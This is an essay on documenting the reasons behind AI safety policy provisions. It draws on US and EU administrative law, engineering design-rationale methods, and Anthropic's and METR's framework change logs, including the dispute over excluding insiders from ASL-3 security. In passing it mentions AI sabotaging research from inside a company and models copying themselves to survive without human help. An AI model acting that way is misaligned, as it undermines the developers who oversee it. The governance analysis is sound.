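The *Administrative Procedure Act* of 1946 governs how American federal agencies make rules. An agency normally publishes a proposal and takes written comments. After considering them, it must "incorporate in the rules adopted a concise general statement of their basis and purpose" (5 U.S.C. 553(c)). The basis is the evidence and legal authority the agency relies on, and the purpose is what it wants the rule to achieve.

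Judges wanted more than the page or two that "concise" suggests. In *Automotive Parts & Accessories Association v. Boyd* (1968), a federal appeals court warned agencies against taking the words "concise" and "general" too literally. It needed to see which major policy issues the comments had raised and why the agency had reacted as it did. In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), another appeals court refused to enforce a food safety rule against a company that smoked whitefish. The rule required enough heat to prevent botulism, and the agency had never answered commenters' objection that this much heat would make whitefish unsellable.

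Rulings like these helped create the duty to answer significant comments. Roughly, a significant comment is one that would require the agency to change the rule if it were correct. An agency can reply briefly to a thousand letters that simply oppose a rule, but it must properly answer even a single letter that points out an error in its calculations.

Agencies print the preamble ahead of the rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The Environmental Protection Agency's Clean Power Plan of 2015 took up about 300 pages there, most of them preamble. But the Code of Federal Regulations, where people look up rules later, generally omits the preamble, so someone who finds a puzzling number there has to follow a citation back to the Register to learn the reason for it.

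Congress has since also asked for brevity again, requiring agencies to post online a plain-language summary of each proposed rule in no more than 100 words.

### What American courts do with the reasons

Under *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision. The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from profiting from shares they bought while the company was reorganising. The commission based its order on earlier court decisions about the duties of people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court found that those decisions didn't support the order and refused to uphold it on other grounds that the commission's lawyers offered. The commission then reached the same result with reasons drawn from its own experience, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947.

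An agency also has to consider obvious alternatives. In 1981 the federal traffic safety agency dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seatbelts. Carmakers were planning to fit nearly all cars with automatic belts that people could detach and leave that way, so the agency no longer expected the rule to save many lives. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court pointed out that this was no argument against requiring airbags, an option the agency had not considered. Agencies don't have to discuss every conceivable option. A developer that followed the same principle and dropped a test because it gave false alarms would explain why it couldn't repair the test.

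The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated isolated swear words on television, then began to treat them as indecent. The Supreme Court allowed the change in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). Under the ruling, an agency must show that it knows it is changing its position and give good reasons for the new policy, but it doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must explain the change more fully if it contradicts its own earlier findings of fact or if people have come to rely on the old policy.

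Companies are tempted to describe changes as clarifications. When Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026, it wrote on its website that the update did not significantly change the substance of the policy. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) repeats this but also lists "some substantive changes" to the threshold, made to better reflect the drafters' intent. The change log comes closer to what *Fox* requires.

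The fourth case, *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), matters most here because a successor tried to explain a predecessor's decision. It concerned Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), which let certain immigrants who had arrived as children apply for two years' protection from deportation. About 700,000 people used the programme. Yet the department had created it in 2012 with a memorandum and no public comment (Wolfman, 2021, *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*). In that respect DACA was more like a company policy than a formal rule.

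In September 2017 the acting secretary, Elaine Duke, ended the programme, saying it was unlawful. A court found this poorly explained. Nine months after Duke's decision, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, issued a second memorandum with further reasons. The Supreme Court held that Nielsen could either make a new decision or elaborate on Duke's reasons. She had not made a new decision, and her reasons bore "little relationship" to Duke's, so the Court ignored them. The Court found Duke's own reasons inadequate, partly because she had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the accompanying benefits, such as work permits.

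*Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents* (Eidelson, 2020) defended the Court's refusal to consider the later reasons. Eidelson had co-written a brief for one group of the programme's defenders. Justice Brett Kavanaugh disagreed with the refusal. According to the Federalist Society, he thought the Court should have focused on Nielsen's memorandum, which he considered a reasonable explanation of the decision. According to a post on the legal blog Notice & Comment, the government had also argued that a lower court had invited the memorandum and that it gave the views of the official then in charge.

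Both sides have a point, because they were asking different questions. Duke's memorandum is the better evidence of why the department ended DACA, while Nielsen's later one showed why it still wanted to. A company can record both original and later reasons, as long as it dates them and doesn't present the later ones as original. If someone at OpenAI now worked out a good argument for the 2021 baseline in its biology threshold, the company should record it as a 2026 argument for keeping that baseline, not as evidence of what the drafters were thinking.

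The duty may not restrain an agency much. Walters (2020), in *Why Proceduralism Won't Save Us from Trump*, doubted that it would hold back a determined agency, and the original *Chenery* dispute supports this view, since the commission prevailed on its second attempt. But the second attempt left a better explanation on file, which is what a later reader needs.

### European recitals

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based, and the Court of Justice can annul an act whose reasons are inadequate. It did so in 1963, under an earlier treaty, in *Germany v Commission*. Germany had asked to import a large quantity of cheap wine at a reduced duty, and the Commission allowed much less. The Commission said that information it had gathered showed Europe already produced plenty of such wine, but it did not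 describe the information. The Court held that the Commission had to set out the main points of fact and law concisely but clearly.

The standard is lower for general legislation, where the institutions usually only have to describe the situation that led to the act and its broad aims. They can therefore often leave a particular number unexplained.

Recitals help people interpret the articles that follow, but they can't override them. The case usually cited for this is *Nilsson* (1998), in which the Court of Justice held that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the provisions of the act. Suppose an article limits "heavy vehicles" without defining them, and a recital mentions damage to bridges by lorries over 40 tonnes. A court could use the recital to decide what "heavy" means. But if the article set the limit at 30 tonnes, the recital could not raise it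 to 40.

This makes recitals a convenient place for promises that legislators can't agree to make binding. Under the EU's drafting guide, recitals should not contain binding rules, but drafters don't always keep them out. During negotiations on the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Parliament wanted people to have a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. The final text of 2016 mentions such an explanation only in a recital. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that the regulation therefore contained no such right. For years, people refused credit by a computer could not be sure whether they were entitled to an explanation. In 2025 the Court of Justice found a right to one in the article on access to personal data.

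### Purposive interpretation in the Code of Practice

Samwald and colleagues open the safety and security chapter of the EU Code with ten recitals. In recital (i), signatories accept that every commitment "shall be interpreted in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks". The drafters call this purposive interpretation, which means choosing whichever possible meaning of a text best serves its aim. The reason they give is that AI develops too quickly for a literal reading to remain effective.

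The recital could affect when developers must test their models. Between full risk assessments, developers must run lighter tests at "appropriate trigger points", which they may define by the amount of computation used in training, among other things. Suppose a developer tests its model each time the training computation doubles, then makes the model far more capable by giving it better tools, with no further training. Read narrowly, the developer's rule doesn't require a new test. But under recital (i), the AI Office could argue that trigger points that miss such a large change were never appropriate. The developer also has to justify its trigger points in its framework, so the office could check whether the developer had considered tools.

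The Code is not legislation, so *Nilsson* doesn't strictly apply to it, but a similar limit probably applies. The Code's deadline for sending a framework to the AI Office is five business days, and no reading of the Code's purpose would shorten it to three.

The other recitals can support opposing arguments. A developer that has kept thin records can cite recital (c), under which the level of detail in documentation should be proportionate to the risk. The AI Office can reply with recital (g), on precaution where scientific data are lacking. Recital (i) helps by identifying one aim to guide interpretation, but "assess and mitigate systemic risks" is too broad to settle many close cases.

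Recital (j) is a better model for a company because it gives the reason for one particular duty. Developers must keep track of information relevant to serious incidents before any incident happens, because the information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time anyone notices a problem. A newcomer can work out from this when the duty would become unnecessary, for example if a company's systems already preserved everything automatically.

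### What long preambles cost

The main complaint about American preambles is that they take too long to write. In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that the work of justifying rules had "ossified" rulemaking, so that agencies avoided making or revising rules. The standard example is the traffic safety agency, which Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst described in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) as largely turning from writing rules to ordering recalls after defeats in court. The wider evidence is weaker. In 2012 Jason and Susan Yackee reported little sign of serious ossification in the rules that the Interior Department issued between 1950 and 1990.

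Length also makes reasons harder to find. Agencies write preambles to withstand a hostile judge, so they tend to answer every objection a lawyer might raise. They may also give several separate reasons for one provision so that it might survive if a court rejects some of them. This is sensible legal drafting, but a successor who wants to revise the provision can't tell which reason persuaded the agency.

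Some agencies put material in preambles that belongs in the rule or should have been open to comment. In 2006 the Food and Drug Administration announced in a preamble that its approval of drug labels blocked many lawsuits under state law. Its original proposal had stated that the rule would not override state law, so nobody had reason to comment on the issue. The Supreme Court refused to defer to the announcement in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009).

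An agency can also use a preamble to make promises that courts seldom treat as binding. It might write that it "expects" to review a rule in three years, and so get credit from people who asked for a review. If no review happens, there is usually little anyone can do.

### What a company can borrow

A company's reasons have less legal force than an agency's. A court will not normally strike down a capability threshold because the developer failed to consider an alternative. Except where state or EU disclosure rules apply, a developer can keep its policy even if it gives a bad reason or none at all.

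One advantage of this is that the company can be brief and admit to guessing. For example, in 2024 Anthropic changed its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help, so that reaching it would prompt further testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had originally chosen the threshold partly to have something in place while it developed a better sense of the threats. An agency's lawyers might well have deleted that explanation, but it is very useful to whoever takes over the policy.

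The drawback is that nobody outside the company sends poor reasons back. The board could take on part of this job. At Anthropic, the board approves changes to the RSP in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The policy requires Anthropic to record the differences between versions in its change log, but it does not require reasons, even though Anthropic usually gives some. A board could refuse to vote on a change until it had a short statement covering what the American courts ask for:

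- the reasons as they stand before the vote, with a date
- the most obvious alternative, and why the drafters rejected it
- an admission that this is a change, if anyone could reasonably have read the old text differently

A company could borrow from Europe a rule about which text prevails. In the Code of Practice, the text of the commitments takes precedence over the flowcharts, as the flowchart captions state. Similarly, Anthropic tells readers in a footnote to its threshold table to treat the column on its own plans as an overview of commitments made elsewhere. A policy could state in one sentence that its explanations help to interpret the thresholds but do not change them.

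A company could be tempted to put promises among such explanations, as drafters are with preambles. The remedy is to label promises by how firm they are. Anthropic does this for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of planned improvements that it describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments". Critics can still object that the goals should be binding, but the label makes clear that they are not.

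### Anthropic's explanations and METR's template

Anthropic already explains more of its policy than most agencies would expect of a company, but it spreads the explanations across the introduction, the threshold table, the footnotes, an appendix and the change log.

Some reasons appear next to the words they explain. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that can replace the rare experts a team would "otherwise" need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. A footnote explains that "otherwise" refers to, for example, a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. This is more helpful than OpenAI's bare reference to 2021, because readers can see that the year indicates which AI models existed. Anthropic still doesn't explain why it chose 2023 over 2022.

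Other explanations are far from the text they explain. The change log, about ten pages after the threshold for automated AI research, contains the clearest statement of that threshold's purpose, which is to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement means AI that helps to build better AI, which then speeds up the work further. Someone who looked up the threshold in the table could easily miss this explanation.

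METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers who must comply with the EU Code and California's SB 53. The November version opens with a key that sorts its clauses by source. Some come from the Code's specific list of what a framework must contain or from the AI Act, some from the Code's general requirement to describe risk management, and some from SB 53. The rest, which include example methods and good practice, have no direct legal source. Footnotes quote the legal provisions behind some clauses.

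If a court struck down SB 53, a company that had used this key could find the affected clauses in minutes. A successor could also see from the key that deleting certain other clauses might break EU rules. But the key doesn't show whether a clause is a good idea. Clauses with no legal source most need a written reason, because a successor can't look up a law to find out why they are there.

The August version has more instructive examples of such reasons. In it, METR put a short explanation under most of its risk tiers. The one for chemical and biological weapons also explains why the tier leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. Radiological weapons would probably kill relatively few people, and an AI model can't overcome the main obstacle to nuclear weapons, which is getting the material. A newcomer could check whether either claim still held. The explanation for cyberattacks describes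 the harm but not why the tier begins when a model succeeds half the time on challenges that take a human expert eight hours.

METR warns that it does not believe the template policy would reduce risks to acceptable levels, but the method of annotation doesn't depend on the quality of the policy. Where METR expects a developer to supply a reason, it leaves a placeholder, such as "[Add justification for chosen trigger points.]" A developer that forgot to fill it in would probably notice before publication.

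### A statement of basis in 100 words

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how short a useful explanation could be. A company's models can reach the threshold in two ways. One is by replacing all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", in which Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and can plausibly attribute much of the increase to automated research. A statement of basis for the second route might read:

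> This threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration in AI research, which could bring many other dangers very quickly. We measure the pace of progress rather than researchers' productivity because doubling productivity may not double the pace. We chose not to count AI that only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, since progress might then stay steady. We count both expected and observed acceleration because safeguards take time to build. We assume we can estimate what progress would have been without AI. If we cannot, or if an earlier warning sign proves easier to measure, we should revise this threshold.

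The first three sentences condense reasons Anthropic published in its threshold table, a footnote and the change log. The assumption in the fifth sentence follows from the definition, which compares actual progress with an estimate. The last sentence comes only partly from Anthropic, which has written that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds but has not set conditions for revising this one.

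The fourth sentence is a guess, because Anthropic's policy does not explain why expected acceleration should count. The omission mattered in November 2026, when the company announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before the filing, the company had reported that its newest released model did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The word "expect" makes these two positions compatible, so the drafters should add their own reason for choosing it while they still remember.

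## Recording why each provision exists: methods from safety engineering

Engineers often have to decide whether it is safe to change a number chosen by someone who has left. Since the 1970s, researchers and engineers have proposed many ways to record the reasons for such choices, from maps of whole debates to one extra column in a table. The short formats suit a safety policy best, because engineers have rarely kept up the elaborate ones.

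### Lost design bases at nuclear plants

The design basis of a nuclear plant is roughly what each safety system has to do and the limits its designers worked to. Outside firms designed most American plants in the 1960s and 1970s and often kept the calculations, so the electricity companies that ran the plants had the equipment and the drawings but not always the reasons behind the design. In the 1980s, inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that some companies had modified safety systems without fully understanding the original design.

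Suppose a nuclear plant's manual requires a valve to close within 10 seconds. The reason is in an old accident calculation, which shows that a pump would fail if the valve took longer. An engineer wants to fit a more reliable motor that closes the valve in 15 seconds. Without the calculation, this looks like an improvement. American rules let a plant make certain changes without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval if its own staff find that they meet certain safety criteria, but the staff can't judge this properly if they don't know why the limit is 10 seconds.

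Many companies set out to reconstruct their design bases by collecting papers from the original firms, interviewing engineers and redoing missing calculations. The NRC encouraged this work in 1992 but did not require it. In October 1996, after serious problems at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, it told operators across the country to explain how they knew that their plants matched their design bases. Millstone's three reactors were already shut down. Two restarted, in 1998 and 1999, and the third never did. The Cook plant in Michigan shut down both its reactors in September 1997, after an NRC design inspection raised doubts about its emergency cooling, and neither ran again until 2000.

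Missing records were only part of the trouble. Millstone, for example, had also mistreated employees who raised safety concerns. But the shutdowns show how expensive it can be to prove that a system is safe when nobody kept the original reasoning. Some of that reasoning can't be reconstructed, because a new calculation can show that 10 seconds is safe but not why the designer chose 10 rather than 12.

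### Mapping a debate

Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed issue-based information systems (IBIS) in 1970. Fischer, Lemke and colleagues wrote in *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (1991) that Rittel was the first to advocate recording reasons systematically as part of design. In IBIS, people write each issue as a question, attach the possible answers, called positions, and attach the arguments for and against each position. Rejected positions stay in the record. If an argument raises a new question, that question becomes a new issue linked to the old one.

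OpenAI's unexplained 2021 baseline for its biology threshold could have produced a record like this (the arguments are invented):

- Issue: What should we compare a new model's help with?
- Position: The tools available in 2021.
  - For: Several models that each add a little danger can't slip past the threshold one by one.
  - Against: Testers will find it harder every year to recreate the tools of 2021.
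- Position: The best models already on the market.
  - For: This measures what the new model adds to the risk today.
  - Against: The threshold becomes harder to reach with every release.
- New issue: How can testers recreate the tools of 2021?

Allan MacLean and colleagues proposed a tidier method called questions, options and criteria (QOC), which they set out fully in 1991. Designers write a question, list the options, and judge them against shared criteria. In *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale*, Sutcliffe and Ryan describe a lesson that used house shelves as an example. The options included open and glass-fronted shelves, and the criteria included easy access and safety from climbing children.

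For the baseline, the result might be:

| Option | Catches gradual increases in danger | Easy to recreate in tests | Measures what the model adds today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | Yes | No | No |
| Best models on the market | No | Yes | Yes |

The table makes the choice easier to understand than the IBIS list does. Whoever picked 2021 must have cared most about gradual increases. But QOC is a justification of the design, which people may write afterwards, whereas Kunz and Rittel wanted IBIS to capture the discussion as it happened, including arguments that were dropped. A drafter could fill in this table honestly and still leave out the argument that decided the question.

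### Short records of decisions and requirements

The software engineer Michael Nygard proposed architecture decision records in a 2011 blog post. He had noticed that new developers who didn't know the reason for a decision could only accept it blindly or change it blindly. His remedy was a page or two for each important decision, with five parts:

- a short title
- the context, meaning the circumstances and pressures at the time
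- the decision, in full sentences
- its status, such as proposed, accepted or superseded
- the consequences, including the bad ones

Teams number the records and keep them with the software. If they reverse a decision, they write a new record and mark the old one as superseded instead of deleting it. This suits a policy well because a successor can see both the 2021 baseline and whatever replaced it.

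NASA's systems engineering handbook recommends an even shorter record, a rationale in a field beside each requirement. The field covers why the requirement exists, what it assumes, how it relates to the way people will operate the system, and any design choices that constrain it. Suppose a requirement limits the width of a rocket stage because the stage must fit through a railway tunnel on its way to the launch site. With that reason recorded, engineers will know they can drop the limit if they start sending the stage by sea. The handbook also tells engineers to keep the rationale up to date, the step they are most likely to forget.

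A safety policy could have one such field for each threshold. OpenAI's 2023 beta had a column much like this, headed "Rationale for threshold".

### Connecting rules to aims and arguments

In 2000, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, proposed intent specifications, which describe a system at several levels, from its purpose through design principles and required behaviour to its physical design. Each level is linked to the one below and gives the reasons for it. Leveson's main example was TCAS II, which warns pilots of possible collisions. One of its aims is to avoid steering an aircraft into the ground. A design principle therefore prevents the system from telling pilots to descend when they are already low, and the next level gives the exact heights below which this applies.

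In a safety policy, the top level might be preventing biological attacks. The levels below it would be the principle of watching for models that help novices, then the threshold with its 2021 baseline, and finally the tests. Someone replacing a test could follow the links upward to see what the new one must measure. But somebody has to maintain the links, and tests change much more often than thresholds.

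A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which breaks a broad claim into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. They mark assumptions and justifications separately. An assumption is a claim they accept without proof, such as "the novices in our trial are as skilled as real attackers". A justification explains a choice in the argument, such as why they ran a trial with novices. This helps their successors, who should check whether each assumption still holds but can only agree or disagree with a justification.

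Safety cases inspired parts of the 2024 version of Anthropic's RSP, according to the policy's change log. Anthropic now avoids prescribing lists of controls for future models because it found them "overly rigid", and prefers to describe what a developer should be able to argue.

A safety case can also be worthless if the people preparing it treat it as paperwork for a conclusion they have already reached, whatever template they use. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review, by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. They missed the dangers that probably caused the fire.

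### Evidence from design teams

A 1994 study co-written by Mark Stefik of Xerox drew on interviews and observations of people who created and used documents for heating and air-conditioning designs. They often turned to the documents to find out why someone had made a decision, but the reason was often missing.

Karsenty (1996), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Design Rationale Documents*, studied designers working from an earlier mechanical engineering design and a written rationale for it, and checked which of their questions the documents answered. Sutcliffe and Ryan report that the documents answered 41% of the questions. The researcher Janet Burge reads the figure as 41% of only the questions about reasons, which would make the overall result worse. On either reading, the documents were useful but left most questions unanswered. Sutcliffe and Ryan say the unanswered questions included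 some about how the device worked. Someone who inherits a safety policy will likewise need definitions and test procedures as well as reasons.

The most encouraging result comes from a software project at the computer company NCR, described in *Report on a Development Project Use of an Issue-Based Information System* (Yakemovic and Conklin, 1990). While working on a real product, the team recorded its issues, positions and arguments as indented text, much like the list above. Transferring the notes later to gIBIS, a program that displays IBIS records as diagrams, revealed 11 design errors. The team estimated that catching these errors early saved three to six times the cost of using gIBIS.

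This was a single project, the savings were an estimate, and Conklin had helped create gIBIS. *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale* (Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues, 2005), which Conklin co-wrote, later called the study a "limited success". gIBIS led to a commercial program called QuestMap, which a few organisations used heavily before it disappeared from the market.

Sutcliffe and Ryan's own 1997 results were discouraging. They taught QOC to about 12 software designers from one company in roughly 20 minutes, then gave them 15 minutes to plan a safety device for a gas jet. The designers spent 31% of their discussion on the method, for instance on whether "handling power failure" was an option or a criterion. Six designers rated the result and gave it an average of 2.2 out of 7 for including relevant options and criteria. Eight months later, none of the seven who replied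 had used QOC again or expected to.

The test put QOC at a disadvantage, because the designers had only 20 minutes of teaching and no manager had asked them to keep using it. But one of their explanations was that they mostly modified existing software, so they seldom had a fresh set of options to compare. Buckingham Shum (1995) had similarly found that laying out competing options did not suit designers who were developing one complex idea step by step. Safety policy teams may face the same problem, because most work on a policy after its first version is also modification. A revision team may do better with a note on what it changed and why than with a full comparison of options.

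Overall, the evidence is thin. Burge's survey, *Design rationale* (2008), found that after more than 30 years of research, many if not most projects had received little or no testing in practice.

### The writer pays and a later reader benefits

Recording reasons takes the writer's time now and mostly helps someone else later. The computer scientist Jonathan Grudin identified this as a general problem with software for groups. Buckingham Shum and colleagues point out that no designer can be expected to write good explanations purely for a stranger who may never need them. In an AI company, the drafter is busy with the next launch, and the person who benefits may not join for three years.

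Diagram methods make recording rationale more work. Buckingham Shum and colleagues list four things a beginner has to do with every remark: separate the ideas in it, decide whether each is a question, an option or a criterion, give it a short name, and link it to the rest. In *Facilitated Hypertext for Collective Sensemaking* (2003), Conklin, Selvin and colleagues compare learning to do this to becoming fluent in a new language. They and other researchers had assumed in the 1980s that better software would make it easy.

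Both groups concluded that the record has to help the people who make it. In their later method, Compendium, a trained facilitator maps the discussion on a shared screen during the meeting. Participants can see whether the facilitator has understood them and don't have to learn the notation. Compendium's developers have a stake in its success, but the idea is sensible. If two drafters of a safety policy discover from the screen that they mean different things by "novice", the record has already been worth the effort.

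A company can also make the record part of a step the drafter already has to complete, such as getting the board's approval. The drafter can then reuse the record for the change log and for any justification the law requires.

AI has made rationale easier to record. In 2005, Buckingham Shum and colleagues rejected simply filming meetings because extracting anything useful from the recordings automatically was still very difficult. A language model can now turn a transcript into a draft record in minutes, but somebody who was at the meeting still has to check it, since the draft may include a plausible reason that nobody gave.

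### A decision record for Anthropic's insider exclusion

A good template for recording a policy decision is about as short as Nygard's, but adds the options and criteria from QOC and the assumptions from safety cases. It should also include what would justify reopening the decision. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, from 14 May 2025, is a useful test of the template because Anthropic published a reason for the change and critics disputed it.

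The change concerned AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards that Anthropic required for models above certain thresholds. The security safeguards were meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief could run the model without its safeguards. Version 2.2 removed "sophisticated insiders", a term that covered employees with access to systems that process the weights, from the list of people whom ASL-3 security had to stop.

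Two thresholds could trigger ASL-3: the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

The table fills in the template from Anthropic's change-log entry alone.

| Field | What belongs there | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | What prompted the decision, and why now | Blank. |
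| Options | What the drafters considered, including what they rejected | Mostly blank. Anthropic gives the old rule, which explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the new one, which excludes all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. It mentions nothing in between. |
| Criteria | What a good answer had to achieve, and at what cost | Partly blank. Anthropic asks whether the models' abilities and the likely routes to harm call for protection against these insiders. It doesn't mention cost. |
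| Reason | Why this option won | The danger from weapons comes from many people using an unguarded model. A jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards, is more likely to cause that than theft is, and few employees could steal a model. The danger from automated research is mainly sabotage by the AI itself, which requires no theft. |
| Assumptions | What must stay true for the reason to hold | Not labelled, but the reason implies that few employees have the necessary access, that a stolen model would not spread widely, and that theft of a model that automates research would do little harm. |
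| Conditions for reopening | What evidence or event should trigger a review | Blank. |

Anthropic's reason is better than many because it deals with each threshold separately and is specific enough to dispute. But a successor would not know from it why the change happened when it did or when to reconsider the change.

### Greenblatt's objection

Anthropic announced on 22 May 2025, eight days after the change, that it was applying ASL-3 protections to its new model, Claude Opus 4. The next day Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly weakening its requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them.

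Greenblatt disputed each of the assumptions in the table. Anthropic had not explained "systems that process model weights", and the phrase might cover a large share of its technical staff. Criminals commonly break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own employees may not stop outsiders either. A model stolen for its commercial value could then spread to people who wanted weapons. A stolen model that could do research might also help a less careful developer advance quickly.

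Greenblatt also thought Anthropic had applied the wrong criterion. ASL-3 security had to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold, including models much more capable than the first one to need it.

Anthropic has the better case on weapons for models like Opus 4, since a jailbreak that anyone can copy leads more directly to mass misuse than a theft does. Greenblatt was somewhat sympathetic to this argument. Greenblatt's case is stronger on automated research, because Anthropic's explanation covers what the AI might do inside the company but not what a rival might do with a stolen copy.

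The blank "problem" field also allowed a more damaging suspicion. Greenblatt wondered whether Anthropic had briefly broken its own policy because its security did not meet the old standard when Opus 4 needed it. Greenblatt did not claim to know this, and suggested innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep up. In the discussion that followed, someone suggested that strict security might require a second, randomly chosen employee to inspect every command that touches the weights. If such a burden was the reason for the change, Anthropic could have defended it openly. A sentence on what prompted the change would have given critics a specific claim to check.

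The conditions for reopening would have been just as easy to write. For example:

> Review this exclusion if more than 100 people have access to systems that process the weights, if someone steals and publishes any developer's frontier model, or if a stolen model could greatly speed up a rival's research.

The number is invented, but Anthropic could have chosen one. A later change to its policy makes the omission more important. The July 2026 version recommends that once models can automate AI research, developers should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it if other developers do not. Its own plans include keeping central logs of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for worrying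 behaviour by insiders.

Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, so the 2025 exclusion may still affect them. An employee who consulted only the 2025 entry would conclude that sophisticated insiders don't matter much, and would find no reference to the later recommendation.

### How a policy differs from a machine

If engineers discover that a valve can safely take 15 seconds to close, they can change the limit without wronging anyone. But a safety policy is also a promise. Employees may have joined a company because of it, and legislators may have held back from regulating. Even if all of Anthropic's assumptions about insiders were correct, people who had relied on the stricter rule could reasonably object to losing it eight days before it mattered. Engineering templates have no field for this, so a policy record should also include who might have relied on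 the old rule and how much notice they got.

A policy is also usually negotiated, and the people who agreed to it may have had different reasons. A security team might accept an insider exclusion because it frees staff to work on outside attackers, while researchers accept it because it lets them work faster. If the template has one box for the reason, someone will be tempted to write a single respectable explanation that nobody quite held. It is better to record each group's position, as in IBIS. Rittel expected such disagreements and, according to Fischer and colleagues, considered the settling of design disputes "judgmental and political". Conklin and colleagues recall an early hope that once software engineers learned to record their reasons, people in law and policy would follow, but most software engineers never took up the habit.

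Assumptions are also harder to check in a policy than in an engineered system. An engineer can time a valve, but nobody can measure how many employees would steal a model if offered enough money. Drafters should therefore tie the conditions for reopening a provision to things they can count, such as the number of people with access to the model.

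## Publishing change logs, marked-up comparisons and old versions

Companies usually keep their decision records internal, so everyone else learns about a revision from what the company publishes with it. That can include a change log, a redline (a copy of the new text with every addition and deletion marked) and the old versions themselves. A change log gives reasons, but the company chooses what goes into it. A redline shows every change but doesn't explain why it was made. Readers can use the old versions to check both the log and the redline.

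For each revision, a company should:

1. Give the new version a number and an effective date, and print both on the cover.
2. Log every substantive change with the old wording, the new wording and the reason.
3. List removed and weakened provisions under their own heading.
4. Publish a redline against the previous version.
5. Keep every old version at an address that never changes.

The first and easiest step is to label each version clearly, but companies still get it wrong. Anthropic put only a date on the cover of its October 2024 policy. Its change log calls that version both "RSP-2024" and version 2.0, and calls version 2.1 "RSP-2025". Version 2.2 followed six weeks after version 2.1, so "the 2025 policy" could mean either of two texts, which differ on whether security has to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic has since put both a number and a date on the cover.

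### How much the logs explain

The change log at the end of version 3.4 (July 2026) of Anthropic's RSP covers nine versions. The table shows how much Anthropic explained in each entry and whether its website offers a redline.

| Version | Effective date | What the log contains | Redline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | "Initial version" | Not needed |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 11 changes, most with reasons | No |
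| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New thresholds without reasons, and a dropped promise with one | No |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | One change, with a reason | Yes |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | A link to a web post | No |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Three changes, one with a brief reason | Yes |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Three changes, no reasons | Yes |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Three changes, one with a brief reason | Yes |
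| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Five changes, three with reasons | Yes |

The entry for version 3.4 is a good model because even employees who dislike the change can see from it what was lost and why. Anthropic used to share completely unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance, but now only has to share them with at least 200 employees. It explained that some information is both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to spread that widely, especially as the company grows.

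By contrast, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic gave no reason in the log. If someone proposes to abolish these powers in 2029, they won't be able to learn from the log what problem the powers were meant to solve.

The biggest revision, version 3.0, has one of the shortest entries in the change log. Anthropic called it a comprehensive rewrite and linked to a post for the details. If that link breaks, the log will no longer explain what changed, and readers will depend on outside descriptions such as *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance.

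Because the entry is so thin, the log omits a small change to the rule about publishing changes, probably made in the rewrite. Version 2.1 required Anthropic to update the public text before any change took effect, but version 3.4 lets it publish the update on the day the change takes effect.

Anthropic also summarizes each version on its website, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the RSP since the previous report. That section is convenient for the report's readers, but several accounts of one revision can easily diverge. For version 3.1, Anthropic described three changes in the log but only two on its website, where it left out a change to how it uses internal feedback on Risk Reports. On the same web page, Anthropic promised to log all further changes in both places. It could avoid such gaps by writing one list and copying it.

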